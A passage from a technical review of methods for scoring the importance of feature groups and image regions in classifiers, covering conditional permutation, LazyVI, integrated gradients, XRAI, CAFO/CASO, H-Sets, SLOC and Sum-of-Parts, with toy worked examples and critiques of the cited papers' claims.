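For a model that predicts a number, the score is the average rise in squared error on test examples. Dividing the score by its standard deviation gives a z-statistic. If the group adds nothing to the other features, this statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and the p-value is the chance that such a group would score at least this high. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the model approach the best possible predictor fast enough as the training data grow.

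Conditional scores become less informative as features become more alike. Chamma and colleagues regard conditional importance as undefined for exact duplicates, and they note that correlations above 0.8 cause serious difficulty, at least for linear models. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often more closely correlated than that. Putting near-duplicates in the same group helps because they then no longer cancel each other's scores.

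Large groups take a lot of computation, since the random forest has to predict every feature in the group. Chamma and colleagues therefore add a first layer to the network that compresses each group into a few weighted sums. The network learns the weights along with its other parameters, and BCPI shuffles the sums instead of the original features. In a simulation with ten groups of 100 features, this method, which they call internal stacking, roughly halved the running time and identified the important groups about as well as BCPI without it.

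In their main benchmark, Chamma and colleagues used 1,000 simulated examples with 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation between groups ranged from 0 to 0.8. Only the first feature of each of the first five groups affected the outcome. Over 100 runs, they compared BCPI with several of the methods that Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) survey in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*.

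Ordinary group shuffling and retraining without each group both ranked the groups about as well as BCPI did. Two methods that test a group on its own, one by shuffling everything except the group and the other by training a model on the group alone, got worse as the correlation between groups increased.

BCPI's advantage was in its p-values. With a neural network as the model, it declared useless groups important about 5% of the time, which was the target. Ordinary shuffling with the same kind of network exceeded the target when the groups were strongly correlated. BCPI with a random forest came closer but still missed the target at the strongest correlations. In this benchmark, the conditional shuffle therefore adds little for someone who only wants a ranking but helps considerably in deciding which groups matter at all. However, the outcome was a linear function of normally distributed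 features, which is a much simpler setting than image classification.

Chamma and colleagues also predicted the ages of 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers from groups of brain measurements and social data. All but one of the brain groups were important at a threshold of p < 0.001, and so were lifestyle and education. After they dropped the groups that missed the threshold, the model was not visibly worse, with an average error of 2.9 years. The model therefore did not need the dropped groups, but the ranking could not be tested because the true importance of each group was unknown.

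Chamma and colleagues did not test BCPI on images, since their brain data were tables of measurements taken from scans. With single-channel images of 224 by 224 pixels, the random forest would have to predict the 256 pixels of a patch from the other 49,920. If it predicted them badly, the remainder would still contain most of the patch's relation to its surroundings, and the conditional shuffle would behave much like an ordinary one. They add that the results can be poor when the important features are spread over all the groups, which could well happen with a grid that cuts across objects.

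### LazyVI: an approximation to retraining

Retraining avoids testing a model on images unlike those it was trained on, but it requires a new network for every region. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) approximate the retrained network instead, using a method called LazyVI, in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*. LazyVI fills the region with its average pixel values in every image, rather than shuffling it, and estimates how well the network could do on the filled images if its weights could adjust.

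The estimate treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights:

new output ≈ old output + (gradient with respect to the weights) · (change in the weights)

LazyVI can then find the best change with a logistic regression that penalizes large changes. It puts the adjusted weights back into the network and runs the network on test images. The score is the rise in log loss, a measure of error that grows as the probability given to the correct class shrinks. A z-test turns the score into a p-value, much as in BCPI.

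Singh and colleagues tested LazyVI on handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, using a small network that distinguishes 8s from 9s. They divided the 28 by 28 images into halves, quadrants and sixteen squares of 7 by 7 pixels. The digits differ mainly in the lower loop, which is closed in an 8 and usually open in a 9, so the researchers predicted that four squares in the lower middle would matter most.

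One of the four clearly did. It covers the place where the lower loop closes and meets the upper one, and it scored 0.031 (p < 0.001 after correction for the number of squares). Two of the others, on the bottom edge, had corrected p-values of 1 and 0.567. The results support only part of the prediction, though Singh and colleagues take them as strong support for it.

The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the larger regions. In the first, the top half scores 0.0338 and is significant, as are three of the four quadrants. In the second, one paragraph later, the top half scores 0.0046 and is not significant, and only the bottom-left quadrant is. Both accounts give the bottom half a score of 0.1291 and single out the same small square, so those two findings are more reliable.

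The comparison with actual retraining is more informative:

| Region | Retraining | LazyVI | Average filling, weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 0.075 | 0.129 | 1.050 |
| Most important square | 0.029 | 1.07 times retraining | 4.10 times retraining |

Filling the bottom half without adjusting the weights exaggerated its importance by a factor of 14, compared with 1.72 for LazyVI. All three methods ranked the regions similarly, so the adjustment mostly affects the size of the scores.

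The time saving is less certain. A final LazyVI fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. But the 4.5 seconds excludes the 30 fits needed to choose the penalty, which account for most of LazyVI's running time. If each of those takes a second or more, the full procedure is slower than retraining a network this small.

In simulations with ten features, LazyVI detected the nine relevant ones at least 96% of the time and wrongly flagged the irrelevant one in 5.9% of runs with a linear outcome and 4.7% with a nonlinear one. The features were independent, so these runs don't test how LazyVI handles overlapping evidence, such as neighbouring patches share. The theory covers fully connected networks whose number of weights grows more slowly than the square root of the number of examples. The digit network has about 42,000 weights and was trained on roughly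 9,400 images, so the theory offers little support for its p-values. Singh and colleagues leave convolutional networks and transformers, the usual image classifiers, to future work.

### Networks with a separate branch for each block

Some networks process each block of features in its own branch, then join the branches in one layer and compute the output from that layer. *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* (Jenul, Schrunner et al., 2021) compares three strategies for ranking the blocks of such a network by importance.

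The composite strategy scores individual features, then takes the sum, mean or maximum of the scores in each block. The feature scores come from VarGrad, which adds small random noise to the input and measures how much the gradient varies. The knock-in strategy keeps one block's values in the joining layer and replaces the other blocks' values with their averages over the training data. The knock-out strategy replaces only the values of the block being scored with their averages.

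Knock-in and knock-out compare the resulting output Y′ with the original output Y through their mutual information, MI, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. With outputs sorted into ℓ histogram bins, the scores are

knock-in = MI(Y, Y′) / log2 ℓ

knock-out = 1 − MI(Y, Y′) / log2 ℓ

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. In the example with two identical patches, replacing one patch with its average of 0.5 changes the outputs from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. The old outputs can still be recovered exactly from the new ones. With two bins, each patch therefore gets a knock-in score of 1, because it is enough by itself, and a knock-out score of 0, because the other patch provides the same information. The pair scores 1 on both when treated as one block.

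The scores do not always span the full range from 0 to 1. Suppose there are eight bins but the outputs fall equally into only two of them, as they might for a confident two-class classifier. The outputs then carry 1 bit out of a possible 3. A block that has no effect on the output gets a knock-out score of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and a block that determines the output completely gets a knock-in score of only 0.33. The scores can still rank the blocks, but a knock-out score of 0.67 does not by itself mean that a block is important.

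Jenul and colleagues tested the strategies on simulated data with 256 correlated features in eight blocks. They varied the size of the relevant features' coefficients, the number of relevant features per block, or both in opposite directions, with and without interactions inside the blocks. They trained 30 networks per setup and kept the 18 to 20 that fitted well. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true ranking.

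| What varies between blocks | Composite, mean | Composite, maximum | Knock-in | Knock-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Number of relevant features | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Coefficients, with interactions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Number, with interactions | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Both, with interactions | −0.40 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

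Each strategy had its own true ranking, based on mean coefficients, maximum coefficients or explained variance, so the columns do not show which strategy is best overall. The two values of 0.58 mean little because seven of the eight blocks tie for the largest coefficient in those setups. The −0.40 is a real failure, because the composite mean followed the shrinking coefficients of the relevant features although the true block means were increasing.

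On a table of breast-cancer measurements, all the strategies ranked the same block first. Only knock-in distinguished between the other two blocks, one of which overlaps with the top block while the other contains little information. Knock-out gave both low scores because the network could work without either one.

Jenul and colleagues did not test the strategies on images. A convolutional classifier mixes neighbouring patches from its first layers onward, so it has no joining layer where each patch keeps its own values. But Jenul and colleagues' definition also allows branches with no layers. In that case, knock-out replaces a patch's pixels with their averages over the training images, which can be done with any image classifier.

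## Adding up gradients over a region

Removal and shuffling need at least one run of the classifier for every region, while gradients need far fewer. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can also compute how fast the class score changes with each pixel, for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network. A region's score can then be the sum of its pixels' scores.

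### Slopes, and slopes times pixel values

A plain gradient map assigns pixel i the derivative ∂f/∂xi, evaluated at the input image. For the four-pixel model f = 2·x1·x2 + max(x3, x4), with x = (1, 1, 1, 0.9) and a baseline of zero, the gradient is (2, 2, 1, 0). The fourth entry is zero because x3 is larger than x4, so a tiny change in x4 does not change the maximum.

These numbers are slopes. Gradient times input converts them to amounts of logit by multiplying each slope by its pixel's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to the usual way of debugging a linear model, which is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. For a linear model, the sum of these products over a region exactly equals the drop in the logit when the region is set to zero.

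The four-pixel model is not linear. Gradient times input gives its pixels scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0, so group A gets 4 and group B gets 1. The total is 5 instead of 3 because, as with the single-pixel drops, the sum counts the product's effect twice. With a product of ten pixels, it would count the effect ten times.

Gradient times input can also miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is a pixel's value. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the pixel scores zero, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If every pixel in a region is on such a plateau, the sum of their scores is also zero.

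### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients fix both errors by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the picture x, instead of measuring it only at the end. The score of pixel i is

IG(i) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi [at x′ + t·(x − x′)] dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the image changes linearly from the baseline to the original. In the four-pixel model, the image at time t is (t, t, t, 0.9t) and the gradient there is (2t, 2t, 1, 0). The gradient's average over the path is (1, 1, 1, 0), and multiplying each entry by the original pixel value leaves it unchanged.

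| Method | Pixel scores | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Removal of whole groups | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, apart from numerical error. At each point on the line, the rate at which f changes is the sum over i of each slope times (xi − x′i), so adding up these rates along the line gives f(x) − f(x′).

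Completeness does not determine how that total is divided among the regions. In the four-pixel model, the sums match removal because no term of the formula contains pixels from both groups, so each group gets the whole of its own term. For f = x1·x2, with one pixel in each group and both equal to 1, the gradient at time t is (t, t), so integrated gradients split the joint effect equally and give each group 1/2. Removing either group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal counts the full joint effect for each group and gives both a score of 1.

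The split also depends on how many pixels each region contributes. For f = x1·x2·x3, integrated gradients give each pixel 1/3, so a region made of pixels 1 and 2 gets 2/3 and pixel 3 gets 1/3. The summed Shapley values are the same for this model. In group B, the two methods give the same total but split it differently. Integrated gradients give pixel 3 everything and pixel 4 nothing, while the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with min(x1, x2) and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

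In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the right total. With 20 points, their formula gives group A a score of 2.1 and group B a score of 1, for a total of 3.1 instead of 3.

The user must also choose the baseline. As with removal, a pixel that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, here because the factor (xi − x′i) is zero.

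A sum over a region can also hide opposite effects. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores in their interiors. Summing the scores over a lesion would give its net contribution but lose this pattern, which led them to conclude that the network focuses on the boundary.

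### XRAI: ranking segments by their average score

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, argue that integrated gradients are more reliable over regions than at single pixels. They built artificial two-pixel classifiers whose output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127. At other grid points the output is a random number no greater than 0.5, and they interpolated smoothly between points. Both pixels matter equally near the peak, but the plain gradient gives both zero because a smooth peak is flat at the top. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel zero because the line from the baseline passes through random outputs far from the peak.

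The sum of the two scores stays reliable because the two pixels are the entire image, and completeness fixes the total for an image. It doesn't fix the total for a region inside the image, so if the pixels belonged to different regions, the region scores would be as erratic as the pixel scores.

XRAI turns the pixel scores into a ranking of segments:

1. Segment the image six times, from fine to coarse, using Felzenszwalb's method, which groups similar pixels by means of a graph. Drop segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.
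2. Compute integrated gradients with a black baseline and again with a white one, and combine them. A pixel that is close to one baseline is far from the other, so neither dark nor bright pixels lose out automatically.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, add up the scores of the pixels that the mask does not yet cover and divide by the number of those pixels.
4. Add the segment with the highest result to the mask, and repeat step 3 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which segments enter is their ranking.

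Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe a version of step 3 that scores the segment together with the existing mask. They used this version for their reported results but say the one above can work better.

Because of the division in step 3, XRAI ranks segments by density (the sum per pixel), not total effect. A segment of 100 pixels with a sum of 1 ranks above a segment of 1,000 pixels with a sum of 2, even if removing the larger segment would lower the output more. In the four-pixel model, the densities are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which preserves the ranking only because the groups are the same size.

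In XRAI, the user chooses the baselines, the number of steps and the segmentation scales. Using six scales at once makes the result depend less on any one scale. With two baselines and 20 to 300 steps for each, XRAI needs 40 to 600 gradient computations, and the region stage needs no further runs of the network. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) points out that any other pixel score can replace integrated gradients.

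Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the ranking by blurring ImageNet photographs and restoring the top-ranked areas step by step. They compared the class probability with the amount of information restored, which they measured by the size of the compressed image. The area under this curve is higher when a method finds the useful parts sooner:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
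| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.278 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.298 |

The comparison between the first and third rows is the most useful, because XRAI starts from those same pixel scores. Grouping them raised the result by 0.17 on ResNet-50 and 0.12 on Inception. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, since a restored patch looks more like a natural image than scattered pixels do. Grad-CAM did about as well as XRAI. It also produces smooth regions, because it scores positions in a coarse late layer of the network.

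Kapishnikov and colleagues also explain why summed attributions should separate a cat from a dog in the same picture. In their example, adding the dog lowers the probability of "cat" from 1.0 to 0.6, and they conclude from completeness that the dog's pixels must sum to −0.4. Completeness does not imply this: in f = x1·x2, adding pixel 2 after pixel 1 raises the output by 1, but pixel 2 is attributed only 1/2. The sum will often have the right sign, as it did in their photograph, but its size depends on how the two regions interact. The example also uses probabilities, so some or all of the drop may come from a higher logit for "dog".

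### CAFO and CASO: letting a penalty choose the pixels

XRAI takes its regions from the image's colours. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) instead finds the group by optimization. It looks for the change to at most k pixels, up to a fixed total size, that would most increase the classifier's loss (its error on the class in question). The pixels in that change form the group, and the size of each pixel's change is its score on the map.

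Checking every set of k pixels is impossible, so they replace the limit on the number of pixels with a penalty. The first-order version, CAFO (context-aware first-order), chooses the change Δ that maximizes

g·Δ − λ1·Σ|Δi| − λ2·ΣΔi²

where g is the gradient of the loss. The λ1 term pushes small changes to exactly zero, and the λ2 term keeps the rest from growing without limit.

Each pixel has its own separate terms in this formula, so the solution is easy to write down:

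|Δi| = max(|gi| − λ1, 0) / (2·λ2)

CAFO therefore subtracts a constant from the size of every gradient, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. Using the output of the four-pixel model instead of the loss, with λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 2, gives scores of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. The model f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 has the same gradient and gets the same scores, even though none of its pixels interact. Singla and colleagues present the group as a way to capture dependencies between features, but in CAFO no pixel's score depends on any other pixel's gradient.

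The second-order version, CASO, adds the term ½·ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of pixels. Each entry of H measures how much a change in one pixel alters the slope for another. In the four-pixel model, the entry for pixels 1 and 2 is 2, and all the others are zero. With the same λ1 and λ2, CASO therefore gives the cooperating pixels 1 and 2 a score of 0.75 each, twice their CAFO scores, and leaves pixel 3 at 0.125.

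In the networks that Singla and colleagues analyse, CASO rarely finds pairs of pixels that interact within a single logit. These networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Near almost any image, their logits are therefore linear functions of the pixels, with second derivatives of zero. The loss still has curvature, but all of it comes from the softmax step that turns logits into probabilities, so CASO measures competition between classes.

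Singla and colleagues also prove that the curvature makes almost no difference when the network is confident and the number of classes is large. Without the sparsity penalty, the CASO map is then nearly a rescaled copy of the gradient. They compared the two maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and found clear differences only where confidence was low. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) ran CAFO and CASO with the penalty on four networks and two data sets. In a test that removes the top-ranked pixels, the two methods had the same average score to two decimal places for all eight combinations of network and data set.

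Singla and colleagues automate most of the settings. They start λ1 at 0.00001 and multiply it by ten until the map is empty. Among the maps with at least 75% zeros, they keep the one with the highest loss. For λ2 they use half the largest eigenvalue of H plus 10, which guarantees a single best solution. Finding the eigenvalues for ResNet-50 took about 4.2 seconds on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Mehrotra and colleagues measured 0.03 to 0.17 seconds per image for CAFO and 1.3 to 16 seconds for CASO.

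The original evidence for the two methods is that their maps look cleaner than those of earlier methods. Singla and colleagues judged the maps by eye, arguing that there was no settled way to evaluate them numerically. A penalty that sets most pixels to zero will produce cleaner maps whether or not the remaining pixels are the right ones.

### H-Sets: growing sets from second derivatives

Mehrotra and colleagues' own method, H-Sets, uses the second derivatives of the logit itself. Since these are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, the method first replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation. It then builds the sets as follows:

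1. Divide the picture into masks with Segment Anything, and compute integrated gradients for every pixel.
2. Take the highest-scoring pixel that lies in an unused mask as the seed.
3. Compute the second derivative of the logit for the seed paired with every other pixel, and add each pixel whose value exceeds a threshold μ.
4. Repeat step 3 from the pixels just added, until the set reaches a maximum size ν or no more pixels qualify.
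5. Discard the masks that contain the seed and start again from step 2, until there are five sets.

Mehrotra and colleagues write that the masks also help keep each set within one region. But their published pseudocode uses the masks only to choose seeds, so a set could spread across the image.

In the four-pixel model, with μ at its default of 0.5, a set that starts from pixel 1 gains pixel 2 and stops, which is exactly group A. H-Sets would miss group B, because it finds pixels that reinforce each other but not pixels that can replace each other. For a smoothed version of max(x3, x4), the mixed second derivative is negative, since raising one pixel makes the other matter less, and Step 3 accepts only large positive values.

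The method scores a set of pixels by drawing random subsets of it. For each subset T, it subtracts the baseline from the image, sets the difference to zero outside T, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then averages the absolute slope of the logit in the direction of this vector along the same straight line integrated gradients use. The set's score is the sum of these averages over the sampled subsets.

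Mehrotra and colleagues' formula adds every subset with a plus sign, so individual effects stay in the score. They nevertheless describe the sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that isolates the joint effect of a group by subtracting the effects of its parts. The scores of all the sets together can also exceed f(x) − f(x′), although the paper claims they never do. In the four-pixel model, the subsets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have averages of 1, 1 and √2, so if the method draws each of them once, group A gets 3.41, more than the whole output of 3. Drawing more subsets raises the score further. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing sets within one picture than to measuring how much a set adds to the logit. Because of the absolute value, they also cannot show that a set counted against the class.

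The user has to set μ, the maximum size ν (2,000 pixels for ImageNet and 3,000 for bird photographs), the number of sets, the baseline and the segmentation method. The scoring stage typically uses 50 to 100 subsets and as many steps along the line. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for integrated gradients. The time grows steadily with the number of sets. With VGG on the bird photographs, it rose from 15.8 seconds for one set to 35.6 seconds for nine. But H-Sets beat integrated gradients, CAFO and CASO in the pixel-removal test on all four networks and both data sets. Mehrotra and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work.

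### Soft local completeness: fitting a map to many regions at once

A useless map can easily satisfy completeness. For example, dividing f(x) − f(x′) equally among all the pixels gives scores with the correct total. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the scores inside any part of the picture should also add up to the classifier's response when only that part is visible and the rest is black.

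A photograph of an owl illustrates the idea. Three masks each black out a different area at the side of the picture, and the classifier's response stays at 0.8 every time. If the scores cannot be negative and must add up to 0.8 for the full picture and for each masked version, all the credit must lie in the central strip that no mask covers.

Most models leave no map that meets every such demand. For f = x1·x2, the response is 0 when only one pixel is visible and 1 when both are. The scores would have to be 0 and 0 and yet add up to 1. The method, SLOC, settles for a compromise:

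1. Draw random masks made of square patches, each visible with probability p, and fill the hidden patches with black.
2. Run the classifier on each masked picture and subtract its output on an all-black picture. The result is the response r.
3. Start from an initial map and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the average of (r − sum of the visible scores)² / (number of visible pixels), plus one penalty for large scores and another for differences between neighbouring pixels.
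4. Stop after 500 adjustments.

For f = x1·x2, with each of the three possible masks used once and no penalties, the best compromise gives each pixel a score of 1/4. These scores sum to 1/2, but the response to the full image is 1. SLOC's scores are therefore not exactly complete for the whole image, but they come closer to completeness for its parts.

The gradients in step 3 are those of the fitting error with respect to the map, not of the classifier with respect to the pixels. Like LIME, SLOC needs only the classifier's outputs and fits a weighted sum to those outputs on masked pictures. SLOC has a weight for every pixel instead of every segment and no constant term. Its smoothness penalty partly replaces LIME's segments by encouraging neighboring pixels to have similar weights. The user chooses the number and size of the patches, p, the strengths of the two penalties and the baseline.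 SLOC runs the classifier once per mask and doesn't need to run it again during the 500 adjustments.

Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods, though not all of them apply to every network. The table shows some of the results on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Deletion measures the average class score, in per cent, as pixels disappear in order of importance, so lower is better. Insertion measures it as they appear, so higher is better.

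| Network and measure | SLOC | Best other method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201, deletion | 9.12 | 10.36 | 11.20 |
| DenseNet-201, insertion | 60.53 | 59.69 | 44.08 |
| ViT-Small, deletion | 12.47 | 14.86 | – |
| ViT-Small, insertion | 66.51 | 60.80 | – |

SLOC's lead is larger on the transformer than on DenseNet. When Haddad and colleagues restored parts of a blurred picture and measured accuracy, much as in the XRAI test, four other methods, including Grad-CAM, did better than SLOC on DenseNet. Another version of SLOC reached 65.79 on insertion with DenseNet, but its insertion and deletion scores are not a fair comparison because it tracks the gap between them while fitting each picture and keeps the map with the best result. Even the standard version has some advantage, since it learns from masked pictures and the tests measure how well a map predicts the response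 to them.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, reduces that problem because the networks see birds with missing parts during training. With ResNet-50, SLOC scored 0.78, while the next-best method scored 0.73 and integrated gradients scored 0.63. With the transformer ViT-Base, SLOC scored 0.88 and two other methods scored 0.87. Haddad and colleagues did not include XRAI, CAFO or CASO in any of these comparisons, so it is unclear whether fitting a map to the responses of many regions works better than adding up gradients over good segments.

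## What has been proved about pixel scores and group scores

For f = x1·x2, no pair of pixel scores matches the model's response to every masked picture, so SLOC's scores can only approximate those responses. You et al. prove a more general result of this kind to support Sum-of-Parts, a classifier that learns its own groups of pixels. Other proofs concern what information about a network a pixel map can contain, and how much a network's output can change when pixels change.

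### Scores that have to predict every masked picture

You and colleagues judge a list of scores by whether it predicts the model's output on every subset of the pixels. When only the pixels in a set S are visible, the insertion error is

|f(S visible) − f(baseline) − sum of the scores that count|

A pixel's score counts if the pixel is visible, while a group's score counts only if all its pixels are visible. The deletion error instead compares the drop in output after removing the pixels in S with the sum of the scores of every group that has lost at least one pixel.

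Take f = x1·x2 with both pixels equal to 1, a baseline of zero and pixel scores a and b. The output is 0 unless both pixels are visible, so the insertion errors over all subsets add up to

|a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|

The three numbers inside the absolute value bars sum to 1, so the total error is at least 1 for any choice of a and b. A single group {1,2} with a score of 1 has no error, because its score counts only when both pixels are visible. For deletion, the total error is also at least 1 for pixel scores and 0 for the group.

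For larger models, You et al. used linear programming to find the smallest possible total error. Their deletion example is a product of d pixels, and their insertion example is a sum of two products that share a third of the pixels. They solved both problems for 2 to 20 pixels and fitted curves to the results. The fitted error is about −1.03 + e^(−1.171 + 0.665d) for deletion and 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d) for insertion. The exponential growth is a conjecture based on these fits, since the theorems only provide a way to compute the lower bounds.

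The growth in total error is also less serious because the number of subsets grows faster. With 20 pixels, the fitted deletion error totals about 185,000 over 1,048,576 subsets, an average of 0.18 per subset, down from 0.23 with 10 pixels. For the sum of two products, a blank map that gives every pixel zero has a total insertion error of 2·2^(d/3). With 18 pixels, that is 128 over 262,144 subsets, or less than 0.0005 per subset.

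A blank map has a low total insertion error because these models output zero on almost every subset. For f = x1·x2·x3, the blank map's total error is 1, the lowest that any pixel scores can reach. The Shapley values of 1/3 each have a total error of 3, even though they satisfy completeness. A low total error is therefore weak evidence that a map is informative.

The result also has little bearing on the usual insertion and deletion tests. These tests use only the order of the scores, and a map can rank the pixels well without predicting the output on every subset.

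### Groups that overlap

On the positive side, You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero insertion and deletion error. The groups have to match the terms, and terms can share pixels. Consider

f = x1·x2 + x2·x3

with all three pixels equal to 1. The groups {1,2} and {2,3}, with a score of 1 each, predict every output exactly. But there are five ways to divide three pixels into groups that do not overlap, from three single pixels to one group of three, and in all five the lowest possible total insertion error is 2. A grid or a superpixel segmentation is a division of this kind, so the theorem does not show that scoring its blocks is better than scoring pixels.

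The number of groups can also become unmanageable. A polynomial can represent any model's response to hiding and showing d pixels, but it may need up to 2^d − 1 terms besides the constant. In the four-pixel model from earlier, max(x3, x4) alone needs three groups. Pixel 3 gets 1, pixel 4 gets 0.9, and the pair gets −0.9, which cancels their duplicated evidence. Scoring group B as one block gave it a score of 1. Under the counting rule used here, that score predicts an output of 0 when only pixel 3 is visible, but the actual output is 1.

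### A classifier that adds up groups

Sum-of-Parts makes the adding-up true by changing the classifier. For each picture it works as follows:

1. A trained attention module picks up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the image patches.
2. The original network, with its weights frozen, classifies the picture once for each group, with everything outside the group blacked out.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and many of them are exactly zero.
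4. The final logit is the sum of each group's weight times its logit.

A group's contribution is its weight multiplied by its logit, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. A weight of 0.5 on a logit of 10 contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on a logit of 2.

You et al. built the system on a vision transformer and tested it on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with object outlines. They compared it with ordinary attribution methods, which they turned into classifiers by giving the network only the top-scored fifth of the patches. They also compared it with BagNet, which adds up evidence from fixed patches.

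| Classifier | Error rate | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 9.7% | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| Top fifth by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| Top fifth by LIME | 32.7% | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| BagNet | 50.1% | 0.626 | 0.595 |

Sum-of-Parts had lower error than the other classifiers of its type but higher error than the network it was built from. On simulated maps of matter in the universe, its mean squared error was 0.025, nearly three times the original network's 0.009. The relative increase was smaller on a reading-comprehension task, where the error rate rose from 31.8% to 36.6%.

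The attention module might solve the task itself and encode the answer in the shapes of the groups. To check this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the class from the group outlines alone. It was right 0.10% of the time, which is chance level, compared with 13.4% for groups taken from one of the gradient methods.

The zero-error theorem does not apply to the trained system, because it shows only that suitable groups exist for a polynomial, and training may not find them. Sum-of-Parts also picks its groups anew for each input, so the contributions on the full image may not predict the output after some pixels are hidden. Finally, each group passes through the whole original network, and the group's logit can't be used to tell which of its patches mattered.

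Sum-of-Parts might suit someone choosing a new classifier who would accept more errors and up to 20 forward passes per picture in return for an exact account of how the groups combine. Weiqiu You and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about five groups, and using only five would cut the computation to roughly a quarter. Sum-of-Parts is unsuitable for auditing a classifier already in use, because its scores explain a different model that makes different mistakes.

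### Local and complete at the same time

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a limit on pixel scores by counting the numbers needed to describe a network near an image. Near almost any image, a ReLU network is a linear function, f(x) = w·x + b, where w has one slope for each pixel and b is a constant. The slopes and the constant stay the same throughout a region of similar images and change at its border.

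They consider two properties of a pixel map. Weak dependence means that all images in one linear region get the same map, since the network applies the same formula to all of them. The plain gradient has this property. Completeness, in their version, means that some fixed rule can recover f(x) from the map and the image. The rule can be to add up the scores, but any other fixed rule is allowed, so this property is weaker than the completeness used so far.

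No map can satisfy both in general. With a single pixel, the models f = x and f = x + 1 both have a slope of 1. If the map shows the slope, both models get the same map, so no rule can recover their different outputs from the map and x. If the map shows the output instead, it changes with x and breaks weak dependence. With D pixels, a map has D numbers but the formula has D + 1, so some different formulas have to share a map.

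The proof requires the map to change continuously with w and b, but Srinivas and Fleuret do not state this condition. Without it, one score could encode two numbers by alternating their digits. Nobody could read such a map, so the omission hardly matters in practice.

The conflict remains if the rule only has to recover the difference in output between the picture and a baseline, unless the two lie in the same linear region, where the constant cancels out. The conflict also disappears if the network has no constants (biases) in any of its units, because f(x) then equals the sum of gradient times input, and the gradient satisfies both properties.

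Srinivas and Fleuret use integrated gradients to show the consequences. Their model outputs x1 + 3·x2 when both pixels are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Picture | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same formula, 3·x1 + x2, applies to all three pictures, yet they differ in which pixel is more important. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. But integrated gradients should behave this way, because they divide up the whole change from the baseline, and pixel 2 has the steeper slope on the first part of the path. The theorem doesn't make either kind of map wrong, but it means that a reader has to know what each one measures.

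A map with one score per region has even fewer numbers than a pixel map, so it cannot record the network's formula either.

### Full-gradients

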